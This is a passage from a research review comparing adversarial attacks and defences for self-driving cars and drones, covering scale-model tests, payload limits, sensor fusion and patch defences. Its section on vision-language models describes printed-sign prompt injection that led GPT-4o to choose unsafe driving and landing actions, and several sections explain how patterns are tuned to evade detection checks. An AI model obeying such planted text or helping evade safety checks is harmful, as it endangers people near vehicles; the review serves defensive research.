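Using coarse blocks weakened the attack only slightly, probably because each pixel in the images covered 12.5 cm and finer detail would have been lost anyway. Leaving the windows clear weakened it much more, so a real attack is more limited if someone still has to drive the car.

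An attacker drone is much harder to disguise than a patch on a roof. It has to fly close to the victim's camera, where anyone nearby can see and hear it, so changing the colours of its patch would do little to hide the drone.

### Testing without an accident

Researchers can make a car test less dangerous by driving slowly, as Wang and colleagues did at 5 mph, or by using dummy obstacles, as Sato and colleagues did. A driver can also brake. Drones are safer to test in an indoor arena, where motion-capture cameras can also record the drone's exact path, but the arena excludes wind, sunlight and long distances.

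Outdoor tests can require regulatory approval. Du and colleagues say they didn't test every combination of light and movement partly because of the cost of physical experiments, including civil aviation approval and staff.

Scale models avoid most of these problems. If an object and its distance both shrink by a factor of $k$, its width in the image stays the same:

$$\frac{f(W/k)}{d/k} = \frac{fW}{d}$$

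Kong and colleagues used this principle to simulate heights of 30 to 60 m with a model car and a patch 2 cm wide. On grass, their patch lowered the detector's score to 27.4, compared with 30.8 for an earlier patch.

Shrestha and colleagues photographed printed decals on die-cast cars and found no successful attacks. They calculated that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, using the formula

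$$p_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

for $n$ trials without a success. With the usual $\alpha = 0.05$, this bound corresponds to 21 trials. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test was too small to show that the printed decals did worse than the simulated ones.

They also cite two earlier studies of printed patches seen from above. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the real threat may be lower than previous work suggested, and Woo and Lee found a large gap between digital and physical results. Du and colleagues' outdoor results are more favourable to the attacker, but their study measured a drop in the detector's confidence, which doesn't always make the detector miss the car.

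A scale model reproduces the size of a pattern in the image but not the tilt, blur and wind of a real flight. It also leaves out how a drone responds to an attack meant to steer it, so researchers still need a flying drone to test whether the pattern stays in view once the drone starts to move.

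## How do weight, power and onboard computing change the attack?

A drone has to lift its camera, computer and battery, so a small one can carry only simple sensors and run only a small neural network. An attacker drone that carries a printed pattern faces the same limits.

### What the victim can carry

An electric car that uses 15 kWh per 100 km draws 15 kW at 100 km/h, so a 100 W computer would add less than 1% to its consumption. That computer would draw about as much power as an entire large drone. Palossi and colleagues give these orders of magnitude:

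| | Large drone | Medium drone | Nano-drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 50 cm | 25 cm | 10 cm |
| Weight | 1 kg or more | 0.5 kg | tens of grams |
| Total power | 100 W or more | 50 W | 5 W |
| Typical processor | Desktop class | Embedded computer | Microcontroller |

The Parrot Bebop 2, a consumer drone about 15 times as heavy as the nano-drone, belongs roughly in the middle column. In an earlier person-following project, it sent high-resolution images to a desktop computer, which ran the network.

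The nano-drone runs its network on board. An ordinary microcontroller performs a few hundred million operations per second, so Palossi and colleagues added a chip called GAP8, which performs billions per second on less than a tenth of a watt. The chip comes on Bitcraze's *AI deck 1.1*, a 4.4 g circuit board with a black-and-white camera of 320 by 320 pixels. The camera weighs 0.2 g, according to Bitcraze's *AI-deck monochrome camera module* (2021).

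PULP-Frontnet, the person-locating network attacked with flying patches, has three versions. The version that was most accurate in flight has about 300,000 parameters and processed 48 images per second. The fastest version has almost as many parameters but processes 135 images per second on 86 milliwatts, because its input images are only 80 by 48 pixels.

The attacker can fit little detail into such coarse images, as the pinhole calculation showed. But a black-and-white camera records only brightness, so the attacker doesn't have to worry about a printer's colour errors.

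Running the network on board also prevents the Wi-Fi attack that Tian and colleagues used against DroNet. Palossi and colleagues kept Wi-Fi off during normal operation, mainly because it uses far more power than the chip. Without that link, an attacker has to manipulate what the camera captures or find another way into the drone's software.

### Does rounding the network stop a patch?

Computers usually train networks with 32-bit numbers that can hold fractions. GAP8 has no hardware for calculating with such numbers, so Palossi and colleagues quantised the network, which means that they stored its parameters as small integers. Each takes 8 bits, a quarter of the original memory. If the parameters in one layer range from $W_{\min}$ to $W_{\max}$, the step between neighbouring values and the rounded parameter are

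$$\varepsilon = \frac{W_{\max} - W_{\min}}{127}, \qquad Q(w) = \varepsilon \left\lfloor \frac{w}{\varepsilon} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a layer that ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, the step is about 0.0079, and a parameter of 0.1 becomes 0.094. Palossi and colleagues then trained the network further with the rounding in place. The quantised version located people about as well as the original.

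A patch computed on the original network might work less well on the quantised (rounded) one. Hanfeld and colleagues tested this with a single patch and two target positions. They computed patches on each version of the network and measured every patch's loss on the quantised version. A lower loss means a more accurate attack.

| Method | Computed on the full-precision network | Computed on the quantised network |
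|---|---|---|
| Fixed random placement | 0.401 | 0.162 |
| Joint optimisation | 0.052 | 0.046 |
| Split optimisation | 0.192 | 0.048 |
| Hybrid optimisation | 0.053 | 0.051 |

Patches from the joint and hybrid methods worked almost as well when computed on the full-precision network instead of the quantised one. The joint method's difference of 0.006 is small beside the standard deviation of 0.024 for its quantised-network patches, so it is weak evidence that computing the patch on the quantised network helps. The other two methods did much worse with the full-precision network. Split optimisation did four times as badly, and Hanfeld and colleagues don't explain why its results worsened so much when the hybrid method's did not.

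An attacker who has the full-precision parameters can get around this by rounding them and testing each patch on the rounded copy, so quantisation is a weak obstacle. Moving an attack to a different network is much harder, as shown by tests of the umbrella patterns on trackers they had not been computed for.

Hanfeld and colleagues loaded the stored integers into an ordinary PyTorch model, which let them calculate gradients. Their test therefore covers the rounded parameters, but they did not run it on the drone's own chip.

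### A second sensor

Many cars compare or combine data from several kinds of sensor, which is called sensor fusion. Cameras show detail, lidar measures distance, and radar measures speed and works in fog. In early fusion, the software merges the sensors' data before it looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches the results, for example by checking whether the bounding boxes from lidar and camera overlap enough to count as the same object.

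Sensor fusion makes an attack on one sensor less likely to succeed. If an attacker removes an object from the lidar data, for example, the camera may still detect it. But in their review of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation against a system with fusion. The published success rates of the other 55 may not hold on a car that uses fusion.

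The protection also depends on how the car resolves a disagreement. Suppose an attack fools the camera with probability $p_c$ and the lidar with probability $p_l$, independently. If the car reacts to anything that either sensor reports, then

$$P(\text{hidden}) = p_c\,p_l, \qquad P(\text{faked}) = 1 - (1 - p_c)(1 - p_l)$$

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of fooling each of two sensors, and the car reacts when either one detects an object, hiding an object works 25% of the time and faking one works 75% of the time. If the car reacts only when both sensors agree, the two figures swap. Under either rule, adding the second sensor makes one kind of attack harder and the other easier.

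Real fusion software usually weights its sensors in a more complicated way, which attackers can exploit. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that changes only the lidar data but makes that data dominate the fused result. Another attack falsifies the GPS signal when the car's localisation software gives GPS more weight than better sensors.

Attacking several sensors together undermines the assumption that they fail independently. Cao and colleagues designed a physical object that both the camera and the lidar fail to detect, and a 2024 study extended the idea to camera, lidar and radar. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, found that only 7 of 48 studies of attacks on car perception dealt with sensor fusion. They cite four studies of coordinated attacks on several sensors, and attribute the scarcity of such work to the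 effort of synchronising the attacks, poor simulators and the need for expertise in several fields. Sixteen of the 48 papers proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing it against the attack they studied.

Khan, Islam and Hasan also tried to show that a coordinated attack can defeat fusion. They pasted a pedestrian into a recorded camera image and added matching points to the lidar data. The PointPillars detector then reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. However, they describe PointPillars elsewhere as a detector that processes lidar points. If they used that standard version, the camera image had no influence on the result, and the test shows only that false lidar points can produce a false pedestrian.

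An attacker may only need to delay sensor data, rather than create a false object. Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in a recorded scene, and a fusion network called BEVFusion missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. They inserted the delay themselves, but they cite attacks that slow a detector by more than eight seconds in some cases.

Cars that rely on cameras alone lack this kind of cross-check. They can compare several camera views, but the same printed pattern may appear in more than one of them.

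Besides its main camera, Palossi and colleagues' nano-drone has a gyroscope and an accelerometer that measure its motion, a second camera that tracks the ground below, and a laser that measures height. None of these other sensors detects people, so a false person in front of the main camera doesn't conflict with any other measurement. The drone's filter smooths out brief errors, but not those from a patch that stays in view.

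Larger drones often have backups for the sensors that keep them stable. Flight controllers such as Pixhawk use several motion sensors that respond differently to sound, so a noise that disturbs one may leave another working. These backups don't help a drone check where a person is.

### What the attacker can carry

Hanfeld and colleagues assumed that one attacker drone could carry at most four patches, partly because of its limited payload. Bitcraze's *Crazyflie 2.1+*, a current 29 g version of their drone, has a recommended maximum payload of 15 g. A 20 cm square of ordinary office paper weighs 3.2 g, so four weigh 12.8 g without a frame to hold them. Bitcraze's *Crazyflie 2.1 Brushless* can carry 40 g, the weight of half a square metre of the same paper.

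Air resistance is a further limit. The drag on a flat sheet moving face-on through the air is roughly

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,C\,A\,v^2,$$

where $\rho \approx 1.2$ kg/m³ is the density of air, $C \approx 1.2$ is the drag coefficient of a flat plate, $A$ is the sheet's area and $v$ is its speed relative to the air. For a 20 cm square, the drag is about a tenth of the 29 g drone's weight at 1 m/s and 40% at 2 m/s. In a 5 m/s breeze, it is two and a half times the drone's weight. A nano-drone with a patch is therefore best suited to indoor use.

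Drag also depends on the direction of movement. In the test flights, the attacker drone was meant to draw the victim from side to side while its patch faced the victim's camera. A flat sheet held that way moves mostly edge-on, which causes much less drag than the formula gives. Drag may still have slowed the attacker, as Hanfeld and colleagues say, because the sheet could bend and also catches air from the rotors. But the edge-on movement makes drag a less convincing explanation for the large errors in those flights.

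The battery limits how long an attack can last. The Crazyflie 2.1+ flies for 7 minutes and takes 40 minutes to charge, while the brushless version flies for 10 minutes and takes 60 to charge. A payload shortens the flight time, and the attacker uses some of what remains to reach the victim and return.

An attacker on the ground can use a larger pattern, a heavy loudspeaker or a projector plugged into the mains. A drone that uses a downward-facing camera to hold its position may drift if someone projects a false pattern onto the ground below it, especially indoors or at low altitude. Zhang, Luo and colleagues caution that acoustic and electromagnetic attacks need precise alignment and a source close to the sensor. This is difficult against a moving drone. Equipment on the ground can be more powerful and run for longer, but it may have less reach.

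### Buying a copy to study

A cheap drone is easier to study than a car. In its shop listing *Crazyflie AI-deck*, Unmanned Tech prices the nano-drone's camera and computing board at £160.60. Bitcraze publishes the Crazyflie's source code and circuit diagrams, and the PULP-Frontnet parameters are also public. With this hardware and information, an attacker can mount a white-box attack without breaking into anything.

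The Crazyflie is open because Bitcraze makes it for research and teaching. Manufacturers of consumer drones usually keep their software closed, so a buyer can test patterns on the drone but doesn't automatically get the network's parameters. The buyer can also examine the drone's memory and software updates, which may reveal those parameters. The same is true of a car, but a car costs much more and is riskier to test. A low price therefore makes white-box access easier to get but doesn't guarantee it. The umbrella attack on three consumer drones worked without white-box access.

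### Stopping, hovering and landing

When a car's software detects a fault, it can often brake to a stop. Braking from 50 km/h at 7 m/s² takes about two seconds and 14 m. Other traffic can still hit the stopped car, but the car needs no steering or sensor data to stay where it is.

A multirotor in flight has no equivalent to a car stopping on the road. The Crazyflie's controller corrects the drone's tilt 500 times per second, and if the motors stop, the drone falls. Hovering keeps the drone in place, but it uses up the battery and requires a reliable estimate of the drone's own movement.

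Sharifi and colleagues list three common responses to a lost radio link: hovering, returning home and landing. Returning home usually depends on GPS, which an attacker may also have jammed or falsified. Landing needs a clear area below, which a drone over water or a busy road may not have.

These responses also require the drone to recognise that something is wrong. It can easily detect a lost link, but a printed pattern leaves the link intact. Because PULP-Frontnet gives no confidence score, mistaking a pattern for a person doesn't by itself trigger an emergency response. A car with several kinds of sensor has a better chance of noticing that they disagree and slowing down.

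An attacker may want to trigger a drone's emergency mode. Sharifi and colleagues report demonstrations in which modest radio interference did this to commercial drones. If a drone is set to land in an emergency, someone nearby may be able to take it.

The harm from a drone crash depends heavily on the drone's weight and the height it falls from. Ignoring air resistance, a 29 g drone that falls 2 m hits the ground with about 0.6 joules of energy, while a 500 g drone that falls 30 m hits with about 150 joules. Of these vehicles, the nano-drone is the easiest to study and the least protected against a false image, but it is the least dangerous when it falls.

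## What happens when one method is tried on both cars and drones?

Most comparisons pair one team's results on a car with another team's results on a drone, so the attack differs as well as the vehicle. The commercial tests have this problem too. Three lines of work avoid it by using one method on both vehicles, but in each, something else changed along with the vehicle.

### Searching for conditions that make an agent fail

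Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020), in *SADA*, which they first released in 2018, changed a simulated vehicle's surroundings instead of its camera images. An agent $A$ drives or flies through an environment $E_\mu$, where $\mu$ is a short list of settings, and receives a score $Q$. The settings count as a successful attack if

$$Q(A, E_\mu) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold chosen for the task. The team ran each agent in 1,000 random environments, picked the 100 with the lowest scores, and trained a generator network to produce similar settings. They improved the generator by adding its own output to the pool and training again. Then they tested 100 new sets of settings on each task, without using the agent's parameters at any stage.

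| Task | Random settings that caused failure | Generated settings that caused failure |
|---|---|---|
| Car, straight road | 8% | 100% |
| Car, one turn | 18% | 100% |
| Car, route between two random points | 48% | 100% |
| Drone, race track with 3 control points | 22% | 86% |
| Drone, race track with 4 control points | 30% | 98% |
| Drone, race track with 5 control points | 16% | 92% |

The higher figures for the car don't show that cars are easier to attack, because the car's settings were easier to search. The car had only three settings (camera height, camera pitch and the weather), while the drone's settings were the points that define the shape of a race track. A standard regression method also reached 100% on every driving task, but only 44% on the five-point tracks.

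The criteria for failure also differed. The car's score was its average success on five routes, with a threshold of 0.6, and the drone's was the share of gates it passed, with a threshold of 0.7. The usual difference in software was reversed. The car's network turned images directly into driving commands, while the drone's network predicted waypoints for a PID controller to follow.

Hamdi and colleagues found that small changes in camera height and pitch caused the car to make mistakes, while weather had the least effect. The drone failed on sharp turns. Three control points cannot produce a sharp turn, so the generator put the gates very close together on those tracks. A drone may be unable to fly such a track even if its network makes no mistake, so some of these failures may not be due to adversarial examples. An outsider can't tilt the camera on someone else's car, so the method is better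 suited to finding an agent's weaknesses before release than to attacking it after.

### One attacker for drones and cars that follow a target

Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2021) came closer to a matched comparison in *Learning Image Attacks toward Vision Guided Autonomous Vehicles*. In their simulations, a drone or a car uses a YOLO detector to find a target and steers by the target's bounding box, as a follow-me drone does. Malware alters the images between the camera and the detector. It has a copy of the detector but no access to the vehicle's position or speed.

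The attack uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to choose where a false box should appear, and a generator network to compute the pixel changes that should produce it. The generator takes about 7 milliseconds per image, compared with 307.5 for a method that repeats gradient steps. Only the generator was fast enough for the vehicle, which processed a new image every 100 milliseconds.

Each scene had its own score, averaged over ten runs. In one drone scene, the attack doubled the drone's final distance from the origin, from 16.7 to 33.3. In another, where the attacker tried to push the drone to the right, the score for rightward movement rose from −1.36 to 0.05, so the attack mostly cancelled a movement to the left. In the car scene, the score rose from 1.5 to 70.9. A collision earned 100 points, so the increase would fit about seven collisions in ten runs, but this score can't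 be compared with a distance.

The follow-up, *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris, 2022), gives collision rates for every scene. Each rate covers 50 runs, the last ten from each of five training experiments. The second scene probably used a drone, like the similar scene in the 2021 study.

| Scene | Software after the detector | No attack | Attack on every image | Attack only at chosen moments |
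|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone approaches a car | None | 0% | 76% | 52% |
| Vehicle approaches cars and trucks | None | 0% | 36% | 20% |
| Car follows a car | Kalman filter | 0% | 74% | 76% |
| Car follows a car in traffic | Multi-object tracker | 6% | 2% | 10% |

When every image was attacked, the drone in the first scene and the car in the third crashed almost equally often. Crash rates in the two car-following scenes differed far more, at 74% and 2%.

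The attacker's goal probably explains much of that gap. In traffic, the attacker earned a reward when the car was more than 50 m behind the one in front, where a collision is unlikely. The average final reward rose from 3.7 without an attack to 9.9 with one, so the attacker achieved its goal while causing hardly any collisions. In the simpler car scene, the reward rose and fell with the collision rate (7.4 at 74% and 7.6 at 76%), which suggests that the attacker earned its reward by causing crashes.

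The tracker in the traffic scene may have helped the car, but a simpler attacker that did not estimate the vehicle's state still caused collisions in 30% of runs. The attacker's goal and the tracking software changed from scene to scene, so the collision rates are weak evidence about cars and drones themselves.

### When to attack

An attacker that alters every image is easier to notice, so Yoon and colleagues added a rule for choosing the moment. Let $h_t$ be the attacker's estimate of the situation from the images so far, and $a_t$ the false box that its policy has chosen. The loss $l_t$ measures how badly the altered image would produce that box, so a low loss is good for the attacker. The rule is to attack when

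$$\mathbb{E}[l_t \mid h_t, a_t] < \mathbb{E}[l_t \mid h_t].$$

The left side is the expected loss for the chosen box, and the right side is the average over possible boxes in the same situation. If the average is 0.5, the attacker alters the image when the chosen box has an expected loss of 0.2, but not when it has an expected loss of 0.7.

Two neural networks estimate these values. The program draws a random sample from each estimate and compares the samples, so it sometimes makes the opposite choice when the estimates are uncertain. The published pseudocode reverses the inequality, but the text's explanation and the measured behaviour both fit the rule above.

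With this rule, the attacker altered 55% of the images in the first drone scene and 73% in the simpler car scene. The drone crashed less often than under constant attack, while the car crashed about as often. There are two possible explanations for this difference, neither related to flight. The Kalman filter carries information from one image to the next, so it may have kept a false box in place between attacks. The attacker also altered a larger share of the car's images.

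Yoon and colleagues also tried the method on a real DJI Tello, a small drone, as it tracked a bottle in an office. The drone sent its images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, where the attacker trained for ten minutes and then made the drone crash. This was a single demonstration, and they did not test a real car.

### Printed commands for vision-language models

Some newer systems make high-level decisions with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. The same model can choose a car's next action or a drone's landing site, so researchers can compare the two tasks without changing the network.

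Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether printed commands could change these decisions. Unlike an adversarial patch, the sign contains ordinary words that people can read too, and the model treats them as instructions or as facts about the scene. The attacker looks for the wording and colours $\pi$ that work on as many images as possible:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(p, g(I_i, \pi)) = y_i\big]$$

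Here $g$ adds the sign to image $I_i$, $p$ is the developer's text instruction to the model $f$, and $y_i$ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. A second language model proposes wordings and learns from the ones that fail. A search then combines the wordings with colours. This is a black-box attack, but the attacker must know the developer's instruction and be able to query the model.

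The team tested GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. In the driving task, the model chose an action for a car. In the landing task, it chose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the tracking task, it decided whether a car seen from a drone was the police car it was looking for. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images the team had not used to design the signs.

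| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone: landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone: tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

With GPT-4o, the two drone tasks average 81.2%, almost the same as driving, but they differ from each other by about 20 percentage points even though both use the same vehicle and model. With InternVL, the sign added 18 points in driving, 30 in landing and 52 in tracking. The task and the model clearly matter, but any effect of the vehicle is either too small to see or impossible to separate from theirs.

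The tasks also differ in ways that affect the percentages. The landing and tracking tasks each have two possible answers, while driving has several. The driving images are photographs of real streets, while the drone images come from a simulator. Colour also mattered much more for landing than for tracking. On the images used to design the signs, choosing the colours as well as the wording raised GPT-4o's landing figure from 25.5% to 72.8% and its tracking figure from 86.5% to 92.0%.

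All of these results are component-level. Burbano and colleagues ran a closed loop only for landing, in the simulator AirSim. The drone always chose a clear roof when the sign was absent, but landed on a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when it was present. That rate is higher than the 71.4% for still images, but the scenes and obstacles were different, so the comparison doesn't show that movement helps the attacker.

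For a ground vehicle, the team used a small robot with another robot blocking its way. In response to photographs from the robot's camera, GPT-4o's answer was to proceed in 87.8% of cases when the printed sign was on the obstacle and in 92.5% when the sign was off to the side. These percentages do not measure collisions. One answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but was still to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

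Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, object that such tests mainly measure how a model answers questions. In their own tests, the model also receives a user's instruction and has to write a plan of actions. Most of the seven models detected printed text more than 80% of the time, but several largely ignored it when planning. GPT-5 rarely acted on it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more often.

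The objection is a good reason not to read the *CHAI* percentages as the risk to a complete vehicle. But the main tests by Chang and colleagues covered image editing and household robots, and the researchers give only one example each of a misleading sign for a car and a drone. A billboard made a driving agent turn right when the user had told it to go straight, and a sign made a drone choose an occupied roof.

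Later attacks on large vision-language models would also be worth trying on both cars and drones. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses printed text and needs no queries to the victim model. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, used signs that make a model write much longer answers, which slowed its decision by a factor of up to 6.96. They tested the attack on 3,000 road images and no aerial ones.

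### What a fair test would look like

Each line of work matched some conditions and changed others:

| | Hamdi and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues (2022) | Burbano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network for car and drone | No | Same detector, different trackers | Yes |
| Closed loop for both | Yes | Yes | Only for drone landing |
| Same task | No | Similar | No |
| Same measure of success | No | Collision rate, but different attacker goals | Share of wrong answers the attacker wanted |

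Following a moving target is a suitable task for this comparison because both cars and drones already do it. The two vehicles should use the same type of network and find the target equally often when not under attack. Otherwise, the drone could look easier to fool only because its detector was trained on few aerial images. The vehicles should also move at the same speed, since a faster one travels further while an error lasts.

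Each vehicle then needs two versions of the software. In the short version, the network's output becomes a setpoint almost directly. In the long version, a tracker and an independent check come in between. This is a variation on the two-by-two table of vehicles and network outputs, with the same kind of network in every cell. If $D$ is the average displacement in each cell, the effect of the vehicle is

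$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(D_{\text{drone, short}} - D_{\text{car, short}}) + (D_{\text{drone, long}} - D_{\text{car, long}})\big]$$

and the effect of the software is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(D_{\text{drone, short}} - D_{\text{drone, long}}) + (D_{\text{car, short}} - D_{\text{car, long}})\big].$$

Suppose an attack moves the drone 4 m with the short software and 1 m with the long software, and moves the car 3.8 m and 0.9 m. On average, switching vehicles then changes the result by 0.15 m, and switching software changes it by 2.95 m. Repeating the drone runs at a fixed height would show whether movement in a third dimension makes a difference.

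For a fair comparison, the attacker should have the same goal, the same knowledge of the network and the same number of queries against both vehicles. In one set of runs, the adversarial pattern should fill the same share of the image for the same length of time, to isolate the effect of control. In another, the pattern should be placed where a real attacker could put it, so that the results include the difficulty of keeping it in a drone's view.

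To measure displacement, researchers can repeat each run without the attack and compare the two paths:

$$d = \max_t \|p_{\text{attack}}(t) - p_{\text{clean}}(t)\|$$

Here $p(t)$ is the vehicle's position at time $t$. Researchers should also measure how far the vehicle moved in the direction the attacker chose, because a large $d$ may only mean that the vehicle lost its target. To compare collisions, they should keep both vehicles the same distance from the nearest obstacle, since a metre of error matters more in a traffic lane than in open air. Control runs should use a blank sheet and an ordinary photograph of the target.

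Distinguishing a 60% collision rate from an 80% one takes about 80 runs per condition, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many runs is feasible in a simulator such as AirSim, which Yoon and colleagues used for both their drone scenes and their car scene in 2021. A smaller set of runs with a wheeled robot and a small drone in the same indoor arena could then show whether the simulated displacements are realistic.

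## Which defences work on a car, and which fit on a drone?

A car that keeps detected signs in memory already resists some attacks meant to hide them, though its manufacturer probably added that feature for other reasons. Researchers have also proposed many deliberate defences. Most need extra computation, either during training or while the vehicle is moving, and a small drone has little computing power to spare in flight.

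### What the defences cost

In adversarial training, engineers attack the network while it is learning and train it to give the right answer anyway. Mądry and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem, and the outer part is ordinary training. If engineers take ten gradient steps to compute each attack, training takes roughly eleven times as long. The finished network still runs as fast in flight as one trained normally. But Mądry and colleagues also found that small networks gain less resistance to attacks than large ones, which is a problem for a nano-drone. The training protects only against changes like those in $\mathcal S$, and Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that new kinds of patch can get past a network trained on known ones.

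A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the network's output. PatchCleanser, for example, covers part of an image with a blank mask, classifies the rest, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. Wherever a patch of the permitted size appears, at least one mask position covers it completely. If the labels differ, a second round of masks helps identify the label that doesn't depend on the patch. The guarantee holds for an image if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks.

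With 36 mask positions, PatchCleanser requires the vehicle to classify at least 36 copies of every image, which would slow PULP-Frontnet from 48 images per second to about 1.3. According to Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, its guarantee covers patches of up to 2% of the image, but a 20 cm patch one metre from the nano-drone's camera fills about 4%. PatchCleanser also compares outputs that either match or don't, such as labels. PULP-Frontnet outputs a position, which may shift slightly with every mask, and some masks would hide the person it has to locate.

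Input cleaning changes the picture before the network receives it. Resizing, cropping or smoothing takes almost no time, but Xie and colleagues consider such methods ineffective against a pattern computed with expectation over transformation. The attacker can include the cleaning among the transformations the pattern is designed to withstand. Stronger cleaning takes longer. DiffPure, for example, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the attacker's changes over many steps.

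One cleaning method designed for trackers recalculates gradients several times per image, and Xie and colleagues judge it too slow for a drone. If a tracker normally processes 20 images per second, and cleaning adds ten gradient calculations that each take three times as long as an ordinary run of the network, the drone would process one image every 1.55 seconds. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s would then move 2.3 m between images instead of 7.5 cm. Because the tracker searches only near the person's last position, it may lose them even when there is no attack. A car must also process images quickly, but it can carry a faster computer.

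Consistency checks compare the network's output with other information. Time-Travel compares a road sign with older pictures of the same place. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report that it was 100% effective against recent adversarial examples in sign classification. It works because signs stay where they are, so it offers little help to a drone following a person. Sensor fusion similarly compares data from a car's different sensors.

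### Scoring thirty defences

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues rate each family of defences on four qualities that they consider necessary in an autonomous system:

| Family | Speed | Adaptability to new attacks | Interpretability | Resource efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Input cleaning | High | Low | Moderate | High |
| Several networks combined | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
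| Attack detection | High | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Certified defences | Moderate | Low | High | Moderate |
| Combined frameworks, such as detection with recovery | High | High | High | Moderate |

Adversarial training is inefficient because it takes a lot of computation and memory. Consistency checks are used both in detection methods and in frameworks that combine several defences.

The review also scores 30 individual defences, none of which is adversarial training. Each defence receives between 0 and 1 point for speed ($R$), adaptability ($A$), interpretability ($I$) and efficiency ($E$), and its score is

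$$5 \times \frac{R + A + I + E}{4},$$

rounded to the nearest half. The 15 defences intended for autonomous systems average 3.8, and the 15 general ones average 2.7. The only 5 went to a method that looks for patches that don't fit the scene and fills them in. PatchCleanser scored 4.5 and DiffPure scored 2.

These scores are most useful for ruling out defences that are too slow or too heavy. They are weaker evidence of protection, because none of the four criteria directly measures how many attacks a defence stops. The reviewers assigned the points from published results and their own expertise, and the points don't always match their ratings of defence families. PatchCleanser's score of 4.5 requires at least 3.5 of the 4 points, so it must have at least half a point for adaptability, although the review rates certified defences in general as low on adaptability. The efficiency criterion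 also doesn't distinguish between a car's computer and a nano-drone's chip.

### Three checks against the umbrella

Sharifi and colleagues point out that many conventional security measures are too large, too heavy or use too much power for small drones. Antenna arrays that cancel radio interference are too large, for instance, but frequency hopping needs very little extra hardware. For vision, the lightest option is often to check outputs that the drone already computes.

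Xie and colleagues tested three such checks against their umbrella patterns. PercepGuard checks the tracking box over the last ten frames and raises an alarm if its shape and movement don't resemble a pedestrian's. VOGUES runs a second detector and a network that estimates the person's pose, and raises an alarm if their results don't match the tracker's or if the pose changes implausibly. For each check, the team compared patterns computed without accounting for it to patterns computed to avoid setting it off. The table shows how often the alarm went off, averaged over four trackers.

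| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | not reported | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignores the check | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack that accounts for the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard worked fairly well unless the attacker knew about it, in which case it almost never worked. The patterns' mean score on the team's measure of attack success rose from 53.6% to 57.3% when they also had to evade PercepGuard, and fell to 48.0% when they had to evade VOGUES.

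VOGUES still raised an alarm in 52.4% of cases, far more often than for a person without an umbrella. But an ordinary umbrella set it off even more often, so it was mostly reacting to umbrellas. A drone that landed at every alarm would resist the attack but be useless in the rain. An operator might accept that for a patrol drone in a dry place. The result may also be weaker evidence about the original VOGUES, because Xie and colleagues had to adapt it from tracking several objects at once to tracking one, and rebuild its pose-checking network.

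VisionGuard, which also scored 4.5 in the review, predicts the drone's speed from its recent motion and raises an alarm when the measured speed differs too much. In a simulator, with the drone and the person moving along one line, the attack never triggered the alarm at any threshold the team tried, including some at which normal tracking caused a false alarm. The test used only one attack sequence of about 13 seconds, so it shows that the attack can get past the check but not how often it would.

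VisionGuard was designed for object detectors, which examine each frame separately. An attack on a detector often succeeds in one frame and fails in the next, so the bounding box flickers and the vehicle moves jerkily. A tracker starts each search from its previous result, which keeps its output smooth even when it is wrong. The drone then speeds up gently, as it would if the person were walking away, so a test for sudden changes does not detect the attack.

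A better check would estimate the distance without using the size of the box. Suppose a drone flies at height $h$ over flat ground, and its camera sees the centre of the box, at height $h_b$, at an angle $\varphi$ below the horizontal. The distance along the ground is

$$d = \frac{h - h_b}{\tan \varphi}$$

With $h = 6$ m, $h_b = 1$ m and $\varphi = 30°$, the person is 8.7 m away. If a pattern halves the height of the box, the size rule gives about twice that distance, so the two estimates differ. Comparing them needs hardly any computation, but the check would be less reliable on a slope or when the drone is almost level with the person. Xie and colleagues did not test such a check.

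### Training a policy to fly with false data

Engineers can also defend a drone by training its control policy to act sensibly when its observations are wrong. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) does this with two encoders, networks that compress their input into a short list of numbers. The "teacher" encoder is used only in a simulator. It receives the drone's state and details of the attack: which sensor gives false readings, how large the error is and how long it lasts. The policy learns to fly using the teacher's output.

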